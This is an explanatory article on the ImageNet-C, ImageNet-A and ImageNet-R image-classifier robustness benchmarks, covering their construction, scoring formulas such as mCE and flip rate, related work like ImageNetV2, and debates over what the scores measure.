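# ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as robustness standards in computer vision

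## ImageNet, distribution shift and the people who built the tests

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are three sets of test images for image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, released them with various co-authors between 2018 and 2020. Researchers use them to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when the pictures differ from the ones it learned from. ImageNet-C contains ordinary photographs with simulated noise, blur, fog and the like. ImageNet-A contains photographs that fooled a standard network, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Within a few years, papers from Google, Meta and OpenAI were routinely reporting scores on these sets. Hendrycks and his co-authors offered them partly as an aid to safety. Whether the scores measure safety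 or only a model's general capability is still disputed.

### ImageNet and the "superhuman" classifier

All three sets take their classes from ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings taken from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. Most research uses a smaller part of ImageNet, from an annual competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that from 2012 on this part had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Most papers use the validation images because anyone can score a model on them, so "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means accuracy on those 50,000 images.

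The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Several workers voted on whether each candidate image showed a given class, and the image entered the dataset only if a convincing majority agreed. The organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. The classes are uneven, with 120 separate dog breeds alongside classes such as "cowboy boot".

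A classifier gives an image 1,000 scores, one for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that answer is right. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which is the share of images for which the right class is not among the five highest scores. The leniency makes sense because many photographs contain several objects but have only one label.

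The winning entries' top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet became the first deep neural network to win, and then to 6.7% in 2014 (GoogLeNet), 3.57% in 2015 (ResNet) and 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification track.

The word "superhuman" comes from comparing these numbers with a human error rate based on rather little data. Russakovsky and colleagues had an annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500, choosing up to five classes for each. That person's top-5 error was 5.1%. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, got 12.0%. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reported an error of 4.94% as the first result better than a human's. That result combined six networks; the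 best single network had an error of 5.71%. A human figure from 1,500 images has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, several times the gap between 5.1 and 4.94, so the two results were close to a tie. The winners of 2015 and 2017 did beat the annotator clearly.

But they beat the annotator at an unusual task. Of the human errors, 37% were confusions between similar species or breeds, and another 24% happened because the annotator did not know that the right class was on the list. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases trivial for people.

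About 13% of GoogLeNet's errors were on photographs with a filter that changed the contrast or colours. About 6% were on paintings, sketches, plush toys, statues and other abstract representations, which gave the annotator no trouble. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are, in effect, large collections of these two kinds of image. Russakovsky and colleagues expected the errors on filtered photographs to be fairly easy to fix and those on abstract representations to be harder.

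### Distribution shift and three kinds of robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people test or use it on. Validation accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to how well a model performs under such a shift, because ImageNet's organisers gathered the validation images in much the same way as the training images. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that produces pairs of an image $x$ and its label $y$, and $f$ is the classifier, then ordinary accuracy is $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$, the chance that the classifier predicts the correct label for a pair drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$.

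"Robustness" can mean at least three things here, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Suppose a camera takes its pictures in fog. Nobody chose the fog to trick the classifier, and what its owner wants to know is how often it will be right over the run of bad conditions it is likely to meet. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the ImageNet-C paper, call this corruption robustness and define it as an average:

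$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\right]$$

Each $c$ is a function that damages an image, such as by adding fog. $C$ is the set of these functions, weighted by roughly how often each kind of damage occurs in the world.

Now suppose that someone wants the classifier to fail. This person works out a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, too small for a human viewer to care about, that makes the program give a wrong answer. The result is an adversarial example. Here the average is beside the point, and the quantity of interest is a minimum:

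$$\min_{\delta\,:\,\|\delta\|<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The distortion $\delta$ may be anything at all so long as its size stays below a small budget $b$. (Read literally, this formula has one $\delta$ for all images at once. Attackers normally tailor $\delta$ to each image, which puts the worst case inside the average. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the ImageNet-A paper, write it that way when they train networks against attack.)

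A classifier that is right about 99 of 100 small distortions of an image has an average of 0.99 but a minimum of zero. A classifier can also have a good minimum and a poor average, because thick fog changes an image far more than the budget $b$ allows.

In the remaining case, nobody has altered the picture, but it comes from a different source than the training data. An example is a cartoon of a lighthouse, given to a program whose training pictures of lighthouses were all photographs. A new distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ replaces $\mathcal{D}$, and accuracy becomes $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}(f(x)=y)$, with no damaging function $c$ and no budget. This formula looks simpler than the other two but is the hardest to pin down in practice, because nobody can write out $\mathcal{D}'$, which depends on how someone collected the pictures.

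ImageNet-A falls between adversarial and natural test sets. Its photographs are unaltered, but Hendrycks and colleagues kept only those that a classifier got wrong. They justified this by pointing out that a real attacker can often submit any image, and so can look for a photograph that the target model already misclassifies instead of computing a distortion.

### What researchers knew by 2018

Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper summarises earlier work showing that noise and blur cause neural networks to make mistakes. In 2017 Hossein Hosseini and colleagues made Google's commercial Cloud Vision service fail by adding impulse noise, a scattering of wrongly coloured pixels. In the same year Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam found that people did better than networks on images with Gaussian noise and blur, even after the networks had extra training on noisy or blurred images.

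Robert Geirhos and colleagues, also in 2017, made a similar comparison of people and networks on noisy and elastically deformed images. Extra training on one corruption did not help the networks with others, and they made different mistakes from the people. Igor Vasiljevic and colleagues had already found that training on one type of blur was not enough for other types, and that training on several could slightly lower performance.

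By 2018 it was fairly clear that a network could learn to cope with a particular kind of damage without becoming more robust generally, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also hoped that a fixed, shared set would stop "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

### ImageNetV2

In February 2019, seven months after the first version of ImageNet-C, another Berkeley group showed that classifiers lose accuracy even on new images meant to match the originals. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to recreate the validation set. They collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site also used for the original, choosing uploads from a similar period and giving Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Every model they tested scored 11 to 14 percentage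 points lower on the new images. The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop the group equated with about five years of progress.

One suspicion was that a decade of tuning on the same 50,000 images had produced models that fitted those images and little else. Recht and colleagues separated the possible causes by splitting the difference in error between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three terms:

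$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_{\mathcal{D}})+(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})+(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{S'})$$

Here $L$ is the error rate on a test set or on the distribution behind it. The term $L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{S'}$ is the luck of the draw, and with 10,000 images it comes to about one percentage point at most. The term $L_S-L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the effect of over-tuning. If that were the culprit, the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Across the models, new accuracy followed a straight line:

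$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%$$

For each point of accuracy that models gained on the old images, they gained about 1.1 points on the new ones, and their ranking hardly changed. That leaves $L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_{\mathcal{D}'}$, a real difference between the two collections, as the explanation for the lower accuracy. The group concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones.

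The new images were harder even though the group had carefully matched them by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows its class. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in this matching and explained it with coins. Suppose pile A holds trick coins that always land heads, and pile B holds fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the coins from pile B that landed heads each time, their results match pile A's perfectly, but they are still fair coins. With about ten workers judging each image, some Flickr photographs similarly got a high score by luck, and the matching procedure selected them.

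In the first measurement, the new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the originals, 73% to 71%. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per image, the originals averaged 85.2% and the new images 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

The models did lose the 11.7 points, so the correction changes only the explanation. Most of the loss came from images that people also find harder to match to the label. Misclassifying those images is less worrying than misclassifying ones that people find easy, but accuracy alone does not distinguish the two kinds of error, which is a problem for anyone who collects a natural test set.

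### Who made the tests, and why

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, is dated 4 July 2018. Thomas Dietterich was at Oregon State University. Hendrycks gave Berkeley as his address, but according to a footnote he did the work at Oregon State. The "surface variations" were a second dataset of icons in different styles. In the version for ICLR 2019, one of the main machine learning conferences, Hendrycks and Dietterich replaced it with ImageNet-P, which uses sequences of almost identical frames to test whether a classifier's prediction changes from one frame to the next. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported the research.

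ImageNet-A followed on 16 July 2019, from Hendrycks, Kevin Zhao of the University of Washington, Steven Basart of the University of Chicago, and Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song of Berkeley. The US National Science Foundation partly funded it. These groups overlapped and talked to each other. Ludwig Schmidt, who helped make ImageNetV2, had first suggested that the ImageNet-A team collect natural instances of common corruptions. Steinhardt later helped find the bias in ImageNetV2.

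A larger team introduced ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020). The paper has thirteen authors, three of whom (Frank Wang, Evan Dorundo and Justin Gilmer) were at Google.

Hendrycks and Dietterich cited safety from the start, presenting ImageNet-C in their abstract as a way of "showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". In 2018 most robustness research dealt with adversarial examples, and many researchers used "robustness" to mean only resistance to them. Hendrycks and Dietterich pointed to speech recognition, where researchers worry more about street noise and background chatter than about sabotage, because noise is always present and remains an unsolved problem. Similarly, a deployed vision system will encounter snow and motion blur even if nobody attacks it.

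Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much accuracy networks lose when images are corrupted. They found almost no progress between AlexNet and ResNet, and concluded that "our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman". However, they gave no human scores on their own images. For human performance, they relied on earlier studies and everyday observations, such as how easily people cope with a new Instagram filter.

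In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues added a case from actual use. Health workers in Thailand had tried out a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and it did worse in their clinics than in the laboratory where its developers had tuned it. All three papers are concerned with this kind of failure, but none of them reports tests on a medical system or a self-driving car. In 2020 it was reasonable to guess that a classifier that scored better on corrupted photos of toucans or pictures of embroidered lighthouses would also be safer in a clinic, but nobody had checked.

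## ImageNet-C: simulated corruptions and how they are scored

To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that simulate 15 kinds of image corruption and applied them to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each program has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions, for a total of 3.75 million images. Each version keeps the original photograph's label, so the dataset required no new photographs or labeling.

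### The corruptions

The corruptions fall into four families, and most of them imitate something that happens to real cameras or image files. A network that copes with simulated fog may not cope with real fog, however. The last column of the table gives AlexNet's top-1 error, averaged over the five severities. On clean (unaltered) images, its error is 43.5%.

| Family | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error |
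|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | A photograph taken in low light | 88.6% |
| Noise | Shot noise | Random variation due to the discrete nature of light | 89.4% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors that leave scattered wrong pixels | 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A camera that is out of focus | 82.0% |
| Blur | Glass blur | A view through frosted glass | 82.6% |
| Blur | Motion blur | A camera that is moving quickly | 78.6% |
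| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera that is moving rapidly towards the object | 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow that hides part of the view | 86.7% |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% |
| Weather | Fog | Fog around the object | 81.9% |
| Weather | Brightness | Changes in daylight | 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | Differences in lighting and colour | 85.3% |
| Digital | Elastic | Stretching or shrinking of small regions | 64.6% |
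| Digital | Pixelation | Enlargement of a low-resolution image | 71.8% |
| Digital | JPEG | Traces of lossy compression | 60.7% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich added some randomness where they could. For example, each image has its own fog cloud. The mildest levels barely change a picture and the harshest ones nearly destroy it.

ImageNet-C also comes with four extra corruptions for tuning, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. A researcher choosing between settings can compare them on these four and keep the other 15 for the final test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) and *SwordBench* (2026), however, both describe ImageNet-C as a set of 19 corruptions. An average over all 19 is not comparable with the usual score, and it includes results on images that some researchers have used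 for tuning.

### The rule against training on the corruptions

Training on ImageNet-C's corruptions would be the quickest way to a good score, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage it because earlier studies found that training on one kind of damage did not help with others. The 15 corruptions represent all the damage a network might meet, so a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask researchers to state clearly whether they trained on the corruptions. Researchers may use any other training images, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and distortions that are not in the set, such as uniform noise.

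In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained copies of ResNet-50 on a few of the corruptions and saw the same pattern as the earlier studies. Some robustness transferred to other corruptions, but each copy mostly became robust only to those in its own training images.

However, keeping the exact corruptions out of training may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, using various simple alterations that did not include motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Colour changes did not help, but geometric changes such as shifting the picture helped a lot. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies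 look much like a blur.

Mintun and colleagues then measured this kind of resemblance. They generated many altered training images, used a trained network's internal features to find the alteration closest to a given corruption, and recorded the distance. Across 512 training schemes, the rank correlation between this distance and the test error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They also made a new set of corruptions that look unlike the originals. Training methods designed for robustness did much worse on this set, although some still beat ordinary training.

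Very little exposure to a corruption during training is enough to keep the error on it low. In another experiment, the training images were altered with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

Pictures scraped from the web already include some with blur or compression damage, though nobody adds it on purpose. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images with captions, and easily found pictures that resemble all four families of corruption. They also used features from a trained network to measure the distance between whole collections. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from a new set of deliberately strange distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures. This evidence is indirect, and it does not show how much of a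 web-trained network's score comes from exposure. But if a trace of impulse noise in training is enough, a good score from such a network is weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar damage.

### From error rates to mCE

Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does), so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors on the same images. The result is the corruption error:

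$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A value of 100% means that the classifier does as badly as AlexNet. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better:

$$\text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}^f_c$$

A network can have a low mCE because damage does not bother it much, or simply because it is better at recognising objects and had fewer errors to begin with. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error, which counts only the rise in error above the clean error $E_{\text{clean}}$:

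$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

Take ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's mean error there is 88.6% and ResNet-50's corruption error is 80, so ResNet-50 gets about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% of the noisy images wrong. The clean errors are 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. The relative corruption error is therefore

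$$\frac{70.9-23.9}{88.6-43.5}=\frac{47.0}{45.1}\approx 104\%$$

which matches the published value. (The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets. Read literally, that version would give about 83%.) ResNet-50 beats AlexNet by about 18 percentage points on the noisy images, but it beats AlexNet by about 20 points on clean ones. Noise costs it slightly more accuracy than it costs AlexNet.

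### Had robustness improved since AlexNet?

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a range of well-known networks, all of them trained only on clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
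| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 while the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the fall in mCE resulted mostly from better accuracy, and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed".

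The DenseNet and ResNeXt results complicate this. ResNeXt-50 is only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but its relative mCE is 88.6 instead of 105.0, and the larger ResNeXt-101's is 80.1. So the standstill had already ended when Hendrycks and Dietterich described it. They reported these results themselves and expected even larger networks of this kind to do better.

The apparent lack of progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 also depends on measuring robustness as the difference between corrupted and clean error. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so corruption can raise its error by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's error can rise by 76.1. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) instead divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By the published error rates, AlexNet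 keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy on average over the 15 corruptions and ResNet-50 keeps about 51%, which is substantial progress. The difference is the right figure for estimating how many extra mistakes corruption will cause, but using it to compare a strong network with a weak one is rather harsh on the strong one.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

For the companion set, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for instance, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, tilts slightly or gradually becomes brighter. There are ten kinds of change. The flip probability is how often the network's first choice differs from one frame to the next. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, where $k_i$ is the number of times the answer changes during sequence $i$, it is

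$$\text{FP}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

The denominator is the number of pairs of neighbouring frames, which is the number of times the prediction could change. Frames in noise sequences have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and the average over the ten kinds of perturbation is the mean flip rate (mFR).

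When the image gradually changed in size, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, which is poor but better than AlexNet's 23.5%. ResNet-50 also clearly improves on AlexNet, with an mFR of 58.0. mCE and mFR do not always rank networks the same way. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mFR (66.9 against 72.8).

The formula for the mean flip rate (mFR) does not use the correct label. A model that labeled every image "toucan" would have a flip rate of zero, so the mFR is informative only alongside an accuracy figure.

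### AlexNet as the yardstick

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even one that is always wrong. With an always-wrong baseline, the mCE would be a plain average of error rates, whereas dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the corruptions different weights. AlexNet's error is 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on brightness, so an extra percentage point of error on impulse noise adds about 40% less to the mCE than an extra point on brightness.

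The effect is much stronger in the relative mCE because the divisor is the rise in AlexNet's error. That rise is 48.8 points for impulse noise but only 17.2 for JPEG compression, so a point on JPEG counts nearly three times as much. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG. Without that value, its relative mCE would be about 110 instead of 117.9.

ResNet-50's two highest values, 146 on elastic distortion and 132 on JPEG, are also on corruptions that AlexNet tolerates fairly well. Without those two, its relative mCE would be 99.8. The results therefore support the claim that robustness "barely changed", but I would not rely on the stronger claim in one of the paper's captions that it declined.

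Papers have used different AlexNet figures. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had processed the images in slightly different ways, takes its AlexNet figures from another team's paper, and reports the plain average error alongside the mCE. A small gap in mCE between two papers may come from these differences.

### Equal weights

Hendrycks and Dietterich started from a definition of corruption robustness that weights each kind of corruption by how often it occurs in the world. The mCE instead weights all 15 corruption errors equally, so noise makes up a fifth of the score whether the camera is used at night or in a bright studio.

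This would matter less if the corruptions were independent of one another. To test whether they are, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici trained a network on each corruption and measured how much that training helped with each of the others. The three noises overlapped heavily. All the corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped, but to a lesser degree.

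They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with four networks that had good ImageNet-C scores. The four networks lowered the corruption error by 10 to 22 points on the noises, blurs and pixelation, which make up eight of the 15 corruptions, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven. A researcher can thus improve the mCE a good deal by working on those eight, which are largely one problem.

ImageNet-C also has gaps. The same three researchers pointed out in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) that it has three noises and four blurs but nothing that covers part of the object, shifts it or rotates it. In 2021 they tried two simple corruptions of their own, a plain border around the image and a plain square somewhere on it. Three of the four networks did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on both. The fourth did slightly better with the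 border and no better with the square.

The five severities also have equal weight, although the same level can be much harder for one corruption than for another. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ordinary Inception v3 network on the released files. At severity five, it correctly classified 42.9% of the foggy images but only 3.4% of those with altered contrast. *SwordBench* leaves out severity five on the grounds that it often hides the object.

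### Saved files and image size

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Ford and colleagues found that this damage can greatly reduce accuracy. They trained an Inception v3 network on images with Gaussian noise, which the benchmark's rules discourage, and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise. The network classified 57% of the images correctly when the noise was added in memory, without JPEG compression, but only 10% when it was tested on the released files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

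The measured benefit of training on noise depends on the file format. Averaged over all five severities, this training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was applied in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released files.

In notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the project strongly recommends using the released files so that everyone tests on identical images. However, the noise scores then partly measure how a network handles compressed noise. Taori and colleagues ran both versions and kept the results separate. Other copies of the set also differ. The release notes for TensorFlow's version record a fix to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding, so results from before and after it may differ slightly.

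Image size also affects how much damage several corruptions do, because they work on a scale of pixels. A blur ten pixels wide can wipe out a bird's eye in a small picture but barely soften it in a large one. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) notes that pixelation, which shrinks an image by a fixed factor, also does less harm if the image is large, and describes resizing all images before degrading them for that reason. The standard test uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Hendrycks and Dietterich also provided an edition with larger images for Inception networks. The copy of the corruption code in the software library YAMLE has separate noise settings for 64-pixel images.

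Someone testing a network built for 384-pixel images must therefore either enlarge the released 224-pixel files or run the corruption programs on larger originals. Enlarging the files adds no detail, while running the programs on larger originals with the same settings makes blur and pixelation milder relative to the object. The two scores would not be comparable, even for the same network.

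## ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R: collected images that classifiers get wrong

Unlike ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R consist of new, unaltered pictures. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular network misclassified, while ImageNet-R includes drawings and toys whether or not any network recognised them, so a low score means something different on each set.

### Choosing the photographs for ImageNet-A

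Hendrycks and colleagues wanted harder photographs because ImageNet's test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups. A network can often classify such images correctly by using a spurious cue, such as the green pasture behind a cow. They therefore used adversarial filtration, which means collecting many images and keeping only those that a chosen model gets wrong. Researchers had already filtered language datasets in a similar way, but ImageNet-A was the first image dataset collected with this technique.

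ImageNet-A uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing any two of them would be an egregious error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, is a much more serious error than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. The selection also avoids rare classes, objects that had changed substantially since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), common backdrops ("valley") and classes that tend to appear together, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts 77 organisms, 104 artefacts and 19 other classes in the final list.

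The photographs came from sites including Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife. Users' labels and tags gave a rough first guess at each photograph's class. ImageNet's test images would not have been enough, because filtering would have left some classes with no images.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks. One had extra training on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary 1,000-class network whose predictions were restricted to those 200. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

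Some mistakes were much more common than others (Persian cats and lynxes were a frequent pair), so the team made a shortlist in which no confusion appeared more than 15 times. Graduate students then chose the final images by hand. They had memorised the classes so they would notice if a picture contained two, and they kept only clear, correctly labelled pictures of a single class. The manual work on ImageNet-A and its companion set ImageNet-O took several months.

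For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80 of those, about one in a thousand of the original downloads. With more time, they could have picked hundreds more. If the cap applied to each wrong class separately, the 1,452 photographs must cover at least 97 different wrong classes.

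### Other networks fail on the same photographs

ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in 200 classes. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of them correctly, while random guessing would get 0.5%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students, who knew the class list by heart, also classified about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Someone new to the list would probably do worse.

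The filter guaranteed that ResNet-50 would fail, because it kept only images that the network misclassified. OpenI's *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a copy of the notes to a popular library of image models, warns that a typical ResNet-50 will score 0%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) specifies the ResNet-50 from the software library PyTorch, because versions differ slightly. The 2.17% came from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so retraining corrected very few of the errors.

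Surprisingly, networks that were not used to filter the images also failed on them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues list scores for 27 models in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*. The table below compares some of these scores with the same networks' errors on ordinary ImageNet images from all 1,000 classes.

| Network | Error on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
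|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 1.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 1.15 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 2.11 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 2.95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 2.16 |
| ResNet-50 (newly trained) | 23.9 | 2.17 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 4.81 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 6.05 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 20.7 | 10.2 |

DenseNet-121 scored 2.16% on ImageNet-A. It would have scored around 90%, as on ordinary photographs, if its mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's.

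Earlier results gave good reason to expect less overlap. In 2018 Dong Su and colleagues found that most computed adversarial examples fool only networks in the same family as the one attacked. In 2019 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues found that the errors of the language model BERT did not reliably carry over to GPT-1, a weaker model. The language result may differ partly because Bisk and colleagues removed only the easiest examples, while Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest.

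A later version of the paper includes DeiT, a vision transformer that doesn't use convolutions, the small sliding filters that all the networks in the table rely on. Its base version reached 28.2% accuracy, far better than ResNet-50 but far below DeiT's own accuracy on ordinary images.

The hand selection and the estimated human accuracy of 90% are evidence that the failures aren't simply due to blurred or mislabelled photographs, though the estimate would be more convincing if it came from a proper experiment. It is harder to tell whether the shared failures come from the design of the networks or from their training data. All the networks in the table were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and could have learned to make the same mistakes from them.

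### What the mistakes look like

After looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring kinds of mistake.

Networks overgeneralize from shapes. They classify thin lines radiating from a point as a harvestman, a spider-like animal with very long legs. They also mistake bicycles and even plain circles for tricycles, and keyboards and calculators for digital clocks.

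Networks also rely heavily on colour and texture, which seems to explain some of the dragonfly errors. In one demonstration, a network confidently misclassified an image as a banana, but classified it correctly after the researchers changed the colours.

Backgrounds can also mislead classifiers. A classifier learns to label a whole picture, so it can learn to treat anything that often appears beside an object as evidence of that object. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. These associations are presumably harmless when the object appears in its usual setting.

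Some errors have no obvious story. In different frames of a swimming alligator, the predictions jumped between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

The banana picture comes closest to a test, because the researchers changed one thing and the prediction changed. For the rest, they relied on looking at the images and on heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. They did not count how many of the 7,500 images fall under each kind of mistake, so the list gives plausible hypotheses about why networks fail but does not show how much each one contributes to the score.

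### What a score on a filtered set means

Call the filter network $g$ and the network under test $f$. Leaving aside the cap and the hand selection, the score of $f$ on a filtered set is a conditional probability:

$$\text{score}(f)=\mathbb{P}(f\text{ right}\mid g\text{ wrong})=\frac{\mathbb{P}(f\text{ right and }g\text{ wrong})}{\mathbb{P}(g\text{ wrong})}$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same network, this is zero no matter how good the network is. For any other network, this depends on how much the network's mistakes overlap with the filter's.

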